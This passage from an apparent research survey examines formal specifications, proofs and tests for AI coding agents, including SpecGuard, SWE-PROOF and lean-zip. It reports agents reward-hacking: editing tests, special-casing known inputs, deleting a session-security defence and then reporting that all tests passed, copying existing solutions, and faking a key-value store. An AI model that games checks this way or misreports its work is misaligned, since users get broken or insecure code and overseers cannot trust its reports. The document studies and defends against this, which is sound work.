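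Zhong and colleagues also tried several defences. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. As the mechanism predicts, read-only tests did not stop agents from writing special cases for the tested inputs, because the agents still had a finite list of known inputs.

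Strict instructions lowered GPT-5's reward hacking rate from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. When agents could also stop and flag the task for a person, the SWE-bench rate fell further, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Opus 4.1. An agent working with a verifier should probably have the same option, because a contract can also be impossible to satisfy, and without that option the agent must either fail or find a way around the contract.

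An agent's past work can also make it more likely to cheat. Liang and colleagues had agents keep notes while repairing ten outdated tests, a task that rightly involved changing the tests. With these notes, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the conflicting tasks, up from 29% without them, while Fable 5's rate hardly changed. Much of the extra cheating was editing tests, which a read-only test suite would block.

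### Proving the conflict before the agent starts

The damage from a contradictory test can go well beyond a wrong answer. In one case that Biyani and Dvijotham describe, the task asked for a defence against attackers who take over a user's login session. To satisfy an altered test, the agent deleted the line that provided the defence and reported that all tests passed. SpecGuard, their system, tries to find such conflicts before an agent starts work. (It is unrelated to SpecGuardBench, described earlier.)

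SpecGuard uses three agents. The specification agent reads the request and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result. The test agent translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right. A third agent connects the two by feeding each test's input to the specification and comparing the result with the expected value. All three agents are forbidden to use axioms or `sorry`. The aim is to prove

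¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

or, in words, that no program f satisfies both the specification and the tests. If the request is to keep only numbers that occur once, the specification turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,3,4]. A test that requires [1,3,5] contradicts it, and Lean's kernel can confirm this by calculation. The proof itself is easy. The hard part is making sure that the Lean statements mean the same as the request and the tests.

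Biyani and Dvijotham ran SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks with an altered test. They also ran it on the original versions to measure false alarms. They compared it with a model judge that examined the code and tests and decided by majority vote over five opinions. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Method and model | Conflicts detected | Detected with a Lean proof | Conflicts missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
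|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| Model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2 | none | 39.8 | 0 | 2.3 |

The paper's summary reports 72.8% detected and 51.1% proved, but these are the best results of two different models. It also emphasises that SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge, 8.1% against 39.8%. Most of that difference arises because the judge never answered "inconclusive", so it wrongly cleared every conflict it did not detect, whereas SpecGuard gave no verdict on about a third of the tasks. With the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. A cautious user of SpecGuard could also hold back the inconclusive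 tasks, which would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks but also about 24% of the sound ones.

SpecGuard's main advantage is that anyone can recheck its proofs without trusting the model. It also costs $0.26 per task, compared with $0.84 for the five-vote judge.

A valid proof can prove the wrong statement. A Lean expert audited 60 of the proofs, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3. In one spurious case, the code connecting the specification to the tests reported a failed test whatever the test required, so the theorem had nothing to do with the test, although the verdict happened to be right. Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, 69% came from the connection between specification and tests, and none came from Lean's proof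 checking.

Some proofs may also go beyond what the request supports. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the request did not mention, so "inconclusive" would normally be the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol still produced a proof of conflict in 32% of its runs on those tasks. The specification agent may have inferred the behaviour from the existing code, in which case the proof shows a conflict with that inference, not with anything the user wrote.

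Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from recent GitHub projects and tested SpecGuard on them. It detected nine, eight of them with a proof, wrongly cleared one, and was inconclusive on twelve. The sample is small, but it suggests the method works outside the benchmark, though less often.

SpecGuard treats the written request as authoritative, which is risky when the request is ambiguous. Given "remove duplicates" and a test that requires [1,3,4], the specification agent would probably write a function that keeps one copy of each number. SpecGuard could then prove that the test conflicts with the specification, even though the test was right and the agent had misread the request. The proof would be useful if it prompted someone to ask the user what they meant, but harmful if it led an automatic system to delete the test.

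### Whether a single verifier can be enough

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed check can keep up with improving agents. It says a check must be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and withstand an agent that is trying to exploit it. In its view, tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of the user's intent. Model judges cover more but are easier to fool, and human experts are too slow and expensive.

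The team studied tests, scoring guides, user feedback and evaluator agents, but not proofs. A proof is very hard to exploit and a machine can check it with little computation, but it has no special advantage in reflecting intent.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. This is weaker support than it seems, because a verifier can reject any program submitted without a proof and so doesn't have to decide every case. The stronger argument is that people often cannot state everything they want until they see a program get it wrong.

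Some gaming also leaves no trace in the finished code. While training a model on software tasks, the Qwen Team found that it sometimes retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. The copied code may be correct, in which case it would pass even a perfect specification. A user who only wants working software may not mind, but copying defeats the purpose of training. The team added a judge of task quality and a monitor that watched the agent's actions, which can reveal copying that checks on the output cannot. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

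None of these studies compares how often the same agent, on the same tasks, games tests, properties and contracts it must prove. The nearest comparison is in SpecGuard, where Biyani and Dvijotham also had GPT-5.6 Sol write the specification as an ordinary Python program. When both versions received the original and altered tests, the Python version detected 74.8% of conflicts and the Lean version 73.9%, at almost the same cost. The proofs made the verdicts easier to trust but did not reveal more conflicts. This comparison concerns faulty tasks, not how an agent behaves when it has to satisfy a proof.

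A direct experiment would need to judge the finished code with held-out tests and record the tasks an agent abandons. Without that record, proofs could appear to prevent reward hacking only because the agent finished fewer programs.

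## Whether specifications help agents fix real software

Most of the experiments so far used short exercises or software that already had written requirements. A bug report in a large project is harder to work from. It may describe only a symptom, and the agent has to find the cause among thousands of functions, most of which should keep working as before. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) attached formal specifications to 500 such tasks and measured whether they helped an agent.

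The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that people screened for quality. Each one pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 Python projects with the code from before the fix. The agent submits a patch, and hidden tests determine whether it resolves the issue. Most of the official fixes are small, and the median one adds four lines and removes two.

### From a bug report to a contract

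One issue concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Some histograms came out with part of the plot cut off, because the code calculated the limits of the chart from a simplified outline that left out some points. The specification says that the result must be the smallest box containing every point. For a non-empty list of points, it has two rules:

- Every point (x, y) satisfies left ≤ x ≤ right and bottom ≤ y ≤ top.
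- Each of the four sides touches at least one point.

The first rule alone would allow an enormous box. Together, the rules allow only one box for any list of points, but they don't specify how to find it.

The fix calls an existing function that returns the outline's points, either simplified or complete. A full proof would have to cover that function and all the library code it depends on. Ma and colleagues avoid this by assuming an axiom, in this case that the function returns exactly the original points when simplification is off.

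An agent drafts each axiom and tests it with a fuzzer, which runs the real function to look for an input that violates the axiom, and with the verifier, which checks whether the axiom is strong enough to complete the proof. An axiom may be weaker than what the function guarantees, but it must never describe a function that the fix changes, because the proof could then assume what it is supposed to establish.

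Each task also includes a reference solution and a faulty version that reproduces the original bug, both in the verifier's language. The reference solution must pass verification and the faulty version must fail it. For Matplotlib, the reference solution is a loop that widens the box as it visits each point. A Python patch makes the same change in the repository so that the hidden tests can run on it.

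The researchers built a version of every task for each of three verifiers: Nagini, which checks contracts written in Python; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean itself. The Nagini versions needed 264 axioms in total, the Velvet versions 80 and the Lean versions 3. Lean needs so few because it can often prove a theorem for every possible behaviour of an unchanged function, without assuming anything about that function.

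The specification files are long compared with the fixes. Their median length, including the reference solution, is 100 to 151 lines, depending on the language.

### Three links without a proof

Several mechanical checks guard against weak specifications. For example, the verifier must reject most small alterations of the reference solution, and it rejected 99.2% of about 25,000. Language models then look for flaws in each specification. One tries to write an incorrect program that passes verification, and another looks for a case where the specification and the issue disagree. A third tries to reconstruct the official fix from the specification, because the specification should not give away the answer.

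These attacks exposed weaknesses in the specifications. In a Django task about deleting a database record, an early specification accepted a program that looked up a count in the database when it should have used the count it already had. In the real code, that lookup would take a second query, and one of Django's tests allows only one query. The researchers rewrote the specification so that a program could not read the count from the database. Of 20 later attacks, one produced a program that passed verification, but that program was a correct solution written in a different way, and its patch passed the tests.

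A proof connects the reference solution to the contract and the axioms. Three other links rest on testing and review:

- The contract has to match what the issue asks for.
- Each axiom has to be true of the real function.
- The verified program has to do the same thing as the Python patch.

To check that the patched Python function matches the verified program, the researchers ran both on generated inputs, usually at least 100,000 per task, and found no disagreements. The Velvet and Lean programs first had to be translated into Python, a step Ma and colleagues consider the weakest part of the guarantee. Anthropic's proofs about compiled libraries do not have this gap because they concern the code that actually runs. *SWE-PROOF* describes its tasks as "formally verified rather than tested", but acknowledges that its central claim, that a patch resolves the issue if the matching program verifies,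 is not itself a proof.

### What a correct specification adds

Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 tasks in several settings. The ranges below cover the three verifiers.

| What the agent received | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
| The issue, with instructions to write a specification and verify a solution against it | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
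| The issue and a correct specification, which also reveals the location | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification raised the success rate by about 10 points, to an average of 95.1%. Some of that gain came from showing the agent where to make the change. The specification added 6.9 points over the location alone.

That figure is probably too high. The appendix reports four runs of the main Nagini settings, in which agents that knew only the location resolved between 91.4% and 93.0% of the tasks, always more than 88.2%. In these runs the specification added 4.1 points. This smaller effect is still unlikely to be chance, because in one pair of runs 30 tasks succeeded only with the specification and 5 only without it.

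In the repeated runs, the specification added 4.8 points when the official fix changed a single file and nothing when it changed several, although only 71 tasks had multi-file fixes. For those tasks, the benefit seems to have come from knowing which files to change. The largest gain, 10.7 points, was on 35 tasks where the fix had to make three to five failing tests pass. Those issues may require several separate behaviours, which a specification can list.

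When the agent also had to prove its solution against the supplied specification, average success fell by only 0.9 points. The agent could have weakened the specification to make the proof easier, but it kept at least 99.9% of the supplied clauses in each of four runs. Judges were checking for such changes, so these results do not show what an agent would do unsupervised.

All of these gains are best treated as upper limits on what a user could achieve, because the agents that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the official patch and the hidden tests, which do not exist when someone reports a new bug. In a few tasks, the specification had to include a decision that was not in the issue. In one issue for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, someone reported that a list of probability thresholds could start with a number above 1 and proposed capping the thresholds at 1. The maintainers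 instead made the first threshold infinite, which the hidden tests require, so a user who turned the issue into a contract would have specified the wrong fix.

Ma and colleagues allowed extra disclosure of this kind in 17 of the 500 Nagini specifications, 37 of the Velvet ones and 11 of the Lean ones. If the disclosure decided the outcome of all 17 Nagini tasks, it could account for 3.4 of the 4.1 points, but nothing suggests that it did.

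### Accepted patches that are still wrong

The hidden tests missed many faulty patches. When the unaided agent's patch passed them, an auditor model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the official fix would pass. If it succeeded, the patch no longer counted as correct, and this lowered the share of tasks resolved from 85.0% to 58.2%.

The audit overturned 31.5% of the accepted patches (26.8 / 85.0). The paper gives this share as 26.8%, but 26.8 is the difference in percentage points.

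The results table for this experiment reports an audit of the unaided patches, but one passage in the appendix says that nobody had run it. When the agent wrote structured English requirements before fixing the bug, the same kind of audit overturned 29–32% of the accepted patches, so a rate of about 30% seems plausible for the unaided patches too. Earlier audits of the original SWE-bench also found serious problems. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* reports that success rates fell by more than half after researchers removed cases with weak tests or leaked solutions.

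An issue may permit several behaviours, so a difference from the official fix is not always a mistake. The audit is supposed to discard tests of anything the task does not require, but deciding what the task requires takes judgement.

### Specifications that agents write for themselves

Writing its own specification did not help the agent, which averaged 84.8% across the four Nagini runs, against 85.1% unaided, although it read more than twice as much text per task. One reason may be that the agent often edited the repository before it had a verified program. It did so about three quarters of the time in a stricter version of the setting, which required a verified program as well as a patch. In those runs, the specification probably recorded a reading of the issue that the agent had already chosen.

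To examine the specifications directly, Ma and colleagues asked for a specification and a small program that satisfied it, but no patch. Three model judges, which could run the verifier and the real functions, assessed the results. On average, 56% of the specifications passed: 46.0% in Nagini, 60.0% in Velvet and 61.4% in Lean.

The most common fault was leaving part of the task unconstrained, which affected 42.5% of the specifications. Ma and colleagues call such specifications unfaithful, a term they use only for gaps in covering the required behaviour, not for every difference in meaning from the request. Another 13.1% were unsound, and each of the other faults affected less than 4%. In each of four Nagini runs, the agent's program satisfied its own specification in at least 499 of 500 tasks, so proving was not the obstacle.

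*CodeSpecBench*, by Ma and colleagues, reports a lower success rate on the same 500 issues, with its best model writing adequate specifications for 20.2% of them. The two percentages are not directly comparable because that study used different models and judged specifications by running tests.

The quality of a specification also varied from run to run. Over four attempts in Nagini, the agent wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the tasks, never for 28%, and only sometimes for the rest. Asking for several specifications could therefore help, if someone can recognise the right one.

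One Django issue shows what an incomplete specification can miss. A form for choosing a date crashed the server when a visitor put an enormous year in the web address. Django already handled impossible dates by returning the visitor's numbers as text, and the agent extended this fallback to enormous years. The agent's specification had only two outcomes, a valid date or the fallback, and Nagini accepted the proof on the first attempt.

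The official fix returns "0-0-0" for an enormous year, which the form then rejects as invalid. The agent's patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1", which the form would try to read as a date. The specification did not describe the returned text, so both patches satisfied it. The agent printed the bad text during testing but took it as a sign that the crash was gone. In a separate run, the agent wrote a specification that also left out the returned text, and all three judges rejected it.

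The part of the issue that Ma and colleagues print mentions only the crash. A careful programmer might infer that the form should reject the year, but could hardly guess the exact text "0-0-0". So some of the omissions the judges found may be maintainers' decisions that were not in the issue.

Poor specifications and failed patches tended to occur together. Among specifications the agent wrote alongside a patch, 92% failed the audit when the patch did not resolve the issue, compared with 51% when it did. In the Nagini runs, the patch failed 22.3% of the time when the judges rejected the specification and 2.1% of the time when they accepted it. This does not show that bad specifications caused the failures, because misreading the issue would spoil both the specification and the patch.

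A rejected specification could still be a useful warning, if judges can tell without help which ones to reject. In the audit of specifications written without a patch, the judges could consult the official fix, which nobody has for a new bug. Ma and colleagues say the second audit followed the same procedure, but they don't include the fix in their list of what its judges saw.

### Formal contracts and structured English

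Ma and colleagues also wrote a specification for every task in structured English, using fixed sentence patterns much like those of the requirements in Kiro. With these specifications, the agent resolved 97.8% of the tasks, more than with any of the formal versions.

The English version had no verifier, only a format check. This suggests that the gain on hidden tests comes mostly from stating clearly what the code should do, whether or not a machine can check that statement. The three runs that Ma and colleagues print in full also support this. In those runs, the verifier rejected the agent's work three times, always because of how the agent had written the specification, and none of the rejections revealed anything about the bug.

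*SWE-PROOF* concludes that only formal specifications close the gap left by weak tests. With structured English specifications, success fell from 97.8% on the hidden tests to 80.0% after the audit. With formal ones, it fell from 95.1% to 94.2%, but these patches faced a different check. The agent had to prove that a program met the specification, and model judges had to agree that the patch did the same thing as that program. In the Nagini runs and one other setting, the judges agreed 99.5% of the time.

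None of the patches with a verified program went through the audit used for the English version, and according to the appendix, the two checks are not comparable. A proof checks whatever the contract covers more thoroughly. The audit would probably overturn fewer of the patches with a verified program, but nobody has measured how many.

A fairer comparison applies the same audit to patches written with and without the English documents. The table includes results from SWE-bench Pro, where Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on 242 larger tasks.

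| What the agent received | Passed the hidden tests | Also survived the audit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, issue only | 61.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, with structured English | 73.1% | 31.4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, structured English raised the audited success rate by 21.8 points. Part of this gain came from revealing where the fix belonged. But when the agent knew the location and wrote its own English requirements, only 64.6% of its patches passed the audit. The paper is therefore wrong, by its own figures, to state that a structured English specification brings "none of the improvement" of a formal one.

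### Larger tasks

Formal specifications did not help on SWE-bench Pro. The agent resolved 61.2% of the tasks with the issue alone and the same share when it was also given the location. It resolved 55.8–59.9% with a correct formal specification and 49.2–50.8% when it had to write its own.

The official fixes there change an average of nine functions and 146 lines, compared with two functions and 14 lines on SWE-bench Verified. But the formal specifications describe only slightly more than one function per task. Ma and colleagues suggest that these specifications draw the agent's attention to a small part of the work. This could explain why structured English did better, since those documents tend to cover more, including existing behaviour that the fix should preserve. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not vary how much a specification covered.

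The audit overturned 72% of the unaided agent's accepted patches on SWE-bench Pro. Issues there are about as long as those on SWE-bench Verified, but the fixes are ten times as large, so the maintainers probably chose more of the details themselves. A difference from the official fix is therefore weaker evidence of an error on SWE-bench Pro.

For 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the researchers could not build a specification that distinguished the old code from the new in any of the three languages. Most of these tasks only rename or move code. For example, one renames six commands in a web browser, and a contract about the values a function returns does not cover the function's name.

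### Tests as specifications in repository work

Several other studies from 2026 used tests to guide agents on the same kind of task. Tests avoid the effort of writing formal specifications, but they can just as easily be based on a misreading of the issue.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, assign test writing and repair to separate agents. A test agent reads the issue and the faulty code and writes a test, which must fail on that code. The system then locks the test, and a repair agent can revise its patch up to five times. In one Django task, the first patch checked a value's type but did not check for an empty list. The locked test exposed the omission, and the repair agent corrected it.

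With a small Qwen model as the repair agent, the result depended on who wrote the tests.

| Tests available to the Qwen repair agent | SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Written by the same Qwen model | 57.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |

The Qwen test agent produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix in only 22.2% of its attempts, so many of its tests pushed the repair agent towards the wrong behaviour. Training the test agent raised that share to 62.2%. A repair agent that was also trained resolved 68.3% of the tasks without tests and 72.6% with them, though using tests took more computing time.

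Tao and colleagues point out that a locked test can be wrong even if it fails on the faulty code, because it may check for incorrect behavior or something unrelated to the issue. Their system therefore lets the repair agent submit a patch that fails the locked test if the test appears to be at fault.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) tested three versions of an agent that used specialised test generators in place of the agent's usual attempt to reproduce a bug. All three resolved fewer issues than the original agent. One generator produced valid tests for 70% of the issues, but the agent fixed only two more of those issues than before. This may be because the agent stops as soon as a partial fix passes the test. When the generated test was wrong, the agent did worse than the original.

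Telling agents to write more tests does not seem to help either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of issues resolved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. With the standard instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the issues and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

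Many of these files were hardly specifications. Chen and colleagues found that they contained more commands to print a value than assertions about what the value should be. Agents often used them to see what the code did, and printing a value doesn't check whether it is correct.

*CodeSpec* (2026) reports a small gain from executable specifications when agents add new features. With GPT-5.4-mini on 200 tasks, its system passed 49.9% of the tests, compared with 46.1% for the next best system, and completed 28 tasks, compared with 26. On a separate 100-task version of the benchmark, it passed the largest share of the tests but completed fewer tasks than a simpler agent (17 compared with 24).

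Evidence from everyday development is thinner. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) scored the written specifications in software repositories and looked for links with code quality and development activity. Repositories with higher scores had more issues, commits and pull requests, but this may be because busier projects write better specifications. One developer interviewed for the study described a team that had specified only its database. The agents copied the database's structure into the rest of the program.

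## Errors that remain when the code meets its specification

Nagini accepted the proof for the Django patch that mishandled enormous years, because the specification did not describe the text the code should return. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write that a valid proof supports only the claim "P satisfies R under M", where P is the program, R is the written requirements, and M is a model of the conditions in which the program will run. They call the difference between R and the user's intent the "requirement gap", and the difference between M and the real world the "model gap". A proof does not close either gap, and it also depends on the verifier, the compiler and other supporting software working properly.

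Both gaps can close when the task is small and fixed. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the requirement that the output be (x + y) mod 256 covers them all. But this requirement specifies only the arithmetic, so the circuit's speed, power use and heat tolerance would each need further requirements and a more detailed model.

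### A requirement that nobody wrote down

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known recent example. Its system, Jitskit, uses agents to write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster. A human reviewer investigated and found a random-number generator in the code for reading values. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the case slightly differently, writing that the agent "had stopped storing data".

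The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so its program kept only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read. Its answers were correct, so it passed the correctness checks, and it ran faster because the whole workload now fitted in memory. It would have failed as soon as someone saved a value that the formula could not produce, such as a customer's address.

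Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. Nobody had written that the store must preserve arbitrary values, and the benchmark's values were predictable. But it is debatable whether the requirement was missing, because the example specification that Liu and colleagues print requires a read to return the last value written. If that rule applied in this run to every possible value, the program broke it and could not have been proved correct. A 16-byte seed has 2^128 possible settings, but there are 2^800 possible 100-byte values, the size in the example, so no formula can produce all of them from a key and such a seed. On this reading, the tests failed to enforce an existing requirement, and a contract covering every value would have exposed the trick.

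Another of their cases shows an omission more clearly. The specification for a different store set a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's first workable program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within the first 30 seconds of the evaluation. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. When the researchers added a field for spare memory, the same agent left about 15% free.

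One line in the specification can determine whether code is a hack. In a third case, the keys in the test data were whole numbers with few gaps, and the agent used each key directly as a position in a table. This was fast, but text keys or widely spaced numbers would have collided and produced wrong answers without warning. Liu and colleagues suggest shuffling the keys in the tests to prevent the shortcut. If the real keys will always be closely spaced numbers, they recommend writing that into the specification, which makes the same code a legitimate optimisation.

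### A proof about a model of the code

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications with Claude. Claude described the code's behaviour in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system may change over time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs and race conditions, errors that depend on the order of overlapping operations.

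In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real and call this an excellent way to find them. But they argue that such a run does not prove the code correct. Lean checks Claude's description of the program, and that description might omit the handling of an error, or assume that a function never starts again before its previous call has finished. Lean would still accept the proofs. Someone can confirm that a bug found in the description exists in the SDK by reproducing it in the real code, but it is harder to confirm that a proof that the description has no bugs also applies to the SDK.

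The running example has a gap of this kind. The Lean version of `removeDuplicates` takes a list of integers, but a Python function accepts a list containing values of any type. Python treats `True` and `1` as equal, so the Python version that keeps only items occurring exactly once turns `[1, True, 2]` into `[2]`. The Lean theorem is still true, but it does not cover that list.

Models can also describe a familiar system instead of the one they are given. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark, SysMoBench, in which Claude had to write a TLA+ specification for etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In a specification of another system, ZooKeeper, the model kept old votes that the real program overwrites.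 Across leading models, the specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

People make similar mistakes. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a project in which different team members wrote the specification and the program, with different understandings of how the servers should reach agreement. The team found serious errors that existed only in the specification and bugs in the program that checking the specification could not reveal. It had more success with trace validation, which compares a record of what the running system did with what the specification allows.

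Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator with fixed rules, ideally one proved correct. Correcting a mistaken rule fixes every program it affects, whereas a language model's mistakes have to be corrected one at a time. An easier but less certain check is to run a model of the program and the program itself on the same generated inputs, as Ma and colleagues did for SWE-PROOF.

Even a good protocol specification may leave much of a product uncovered. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* reports bugs in real programs based on Raft, although Raft has a formal specification. It still recommends starting from a formal specification, because that helps confirm that the core design is sound.

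### Faults in the software beneath the proof

In the lean-zip project, AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that it works. (This is separate from Claude's proof about the zlib code in the Linux kernel.) One of the main theorems is a round trip. For any data smaller than 1 GB and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, even though they compress nothing. Other proofs cover parts of the compression format, and the program also passed zlib's test suite.

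*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had it search for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105.8 million runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two faults that the proofs did not cover.

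One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. To create an array with room for n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit computer stores this sum modulo 2^64, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, but the program read data into that space as if it had room for n. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this buffer overflow. The theorem about compression was still true, but its proof assumed that the runtime worked. Lean (2026) fixed the fault on 14 April, and the runtime now reports that it is out of memory in this case.

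The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. It used the size written in the file without checking it, so a tiny file that listed several exabytes of contents made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part, so the problem was a missing specification.

Lean's kernel has had faults too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes one that let false statements pass both the kernel and a second checker. It has since been fixed.

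Earlier studies found the same pattern in systems that people had verified. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that run across several servers.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require a duplicated request to take effect only once |
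| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Unverified code connecting the program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including a specific search for bugs in the protocols. Most of the bugs they did find were in components of only a few hundred lines, where verified code met unverified code. They built a testing toolkit for these components that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is a poor guide to how many commercial software would have, but their location is informative.

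There are similar results for CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source program. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) reports that a random testing tool found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM but none in the verified parts of CompCert. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), the bugs people have found in CompCert were in its specification and its unverified parts. Most were in the final step, which prints the processor's instructions.

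Proofs therefore seem to work very well where people apply them. It makes sense to concentrate testing on the boundary of a proof, especially on code that passes outside data to the verified part.

### Behaviour that contracts on inputs and outputs miss

The contracts for `remove_duplicates` describe the list it returns. They do not mention what else the function may do:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
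    result = [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
    numbers.sort()
    return result
```

This function returns the right answer but also sorts the caller's own list, which could cause errors elsewhere in the program. It passes the example tests, the three property-based tests and Lahiri's two-line postcondition. A contract can forbid this side effect if someone thinks to include the rule. Dafny requires a method to declare which existing arrays and objects it may change. But many side effects, such as sending an email twice or writing a password to a log file, reach beyond the program's memory.

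These contracts do not constrain speed either, and measuring speed on a benchmark has risks even when the code is verified. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database engine that agents wrote and formally verified. GenDB-V's developers report that it is 22 to 61 times faster than two leading systems, Umbra and DuckDB, on a standard set of 22 queries.

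GenDB-V's speedup over Umbra cannot come from processing the queries in the usual way. On the computer used for comparison, Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to run all the queries, and reading the data from memory alone takes about 280, so a system that read the same data could be at most about twice as fast. GenDB-V gets its largest gains by preparing a special data structure for most of the queries while it loads the data. Without these structures, it is still about three times as fast as Umbra, partly because the agents wrote the benchmark's rules for numbering customers and orders into the code. The code checks whether the data follow those rules, so its answers can be correct even if the speed would not carry over to a real company's data.

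Concurrency is harder because a contract for one call does not determine what happens when two calls overlap. Suppose a function withdraws money if the balance is high enough. An account holds $100, and two requests for $80 arrive together. If both read the balance before either changes it, both succeed and the bank pays out $160. Each call would have met its contract if it had run alone. Programs usually prevent this with locks, which make one request wait for the other, but this slows the program. Krentsel and colleagues point out that an agent told to increase speed could remove the locks and still pass the tests, if the tests never make requests overlap in a way that causes the error.

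Verification can address concurrency, but only after people have made many more decisions. For a queue shared by several parts of a program, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations must never appear half-finished to other parts, and what happens if memory runs out. A user who asks for "a queue" is unlikely to have considered any of these questions.

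Appearance is different because the user may not have a rule in mind. A contract can require a button to be 40 pixels wide, but "the page should not look cluttered" has no obvious formal equivalent. Krentsel and colleagues note that people can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. For a page layout, showing the user a picture is probably better than writing a fuller contract.

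Requirements can also change after the proof is finished. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a company that does not realise it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent processes one worth more than $1,000. Nobody had made that decision when the specification was written, so the omission was not necessarily careless. The environment a program runs in can change too, as when a driver update leaves less memory for a program that has been running correctly. In both cases the old proof is still valid, so only monitoring the software in use, or asking people again, would reveal the problem.

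### Whether moving the error into the specification is a gain

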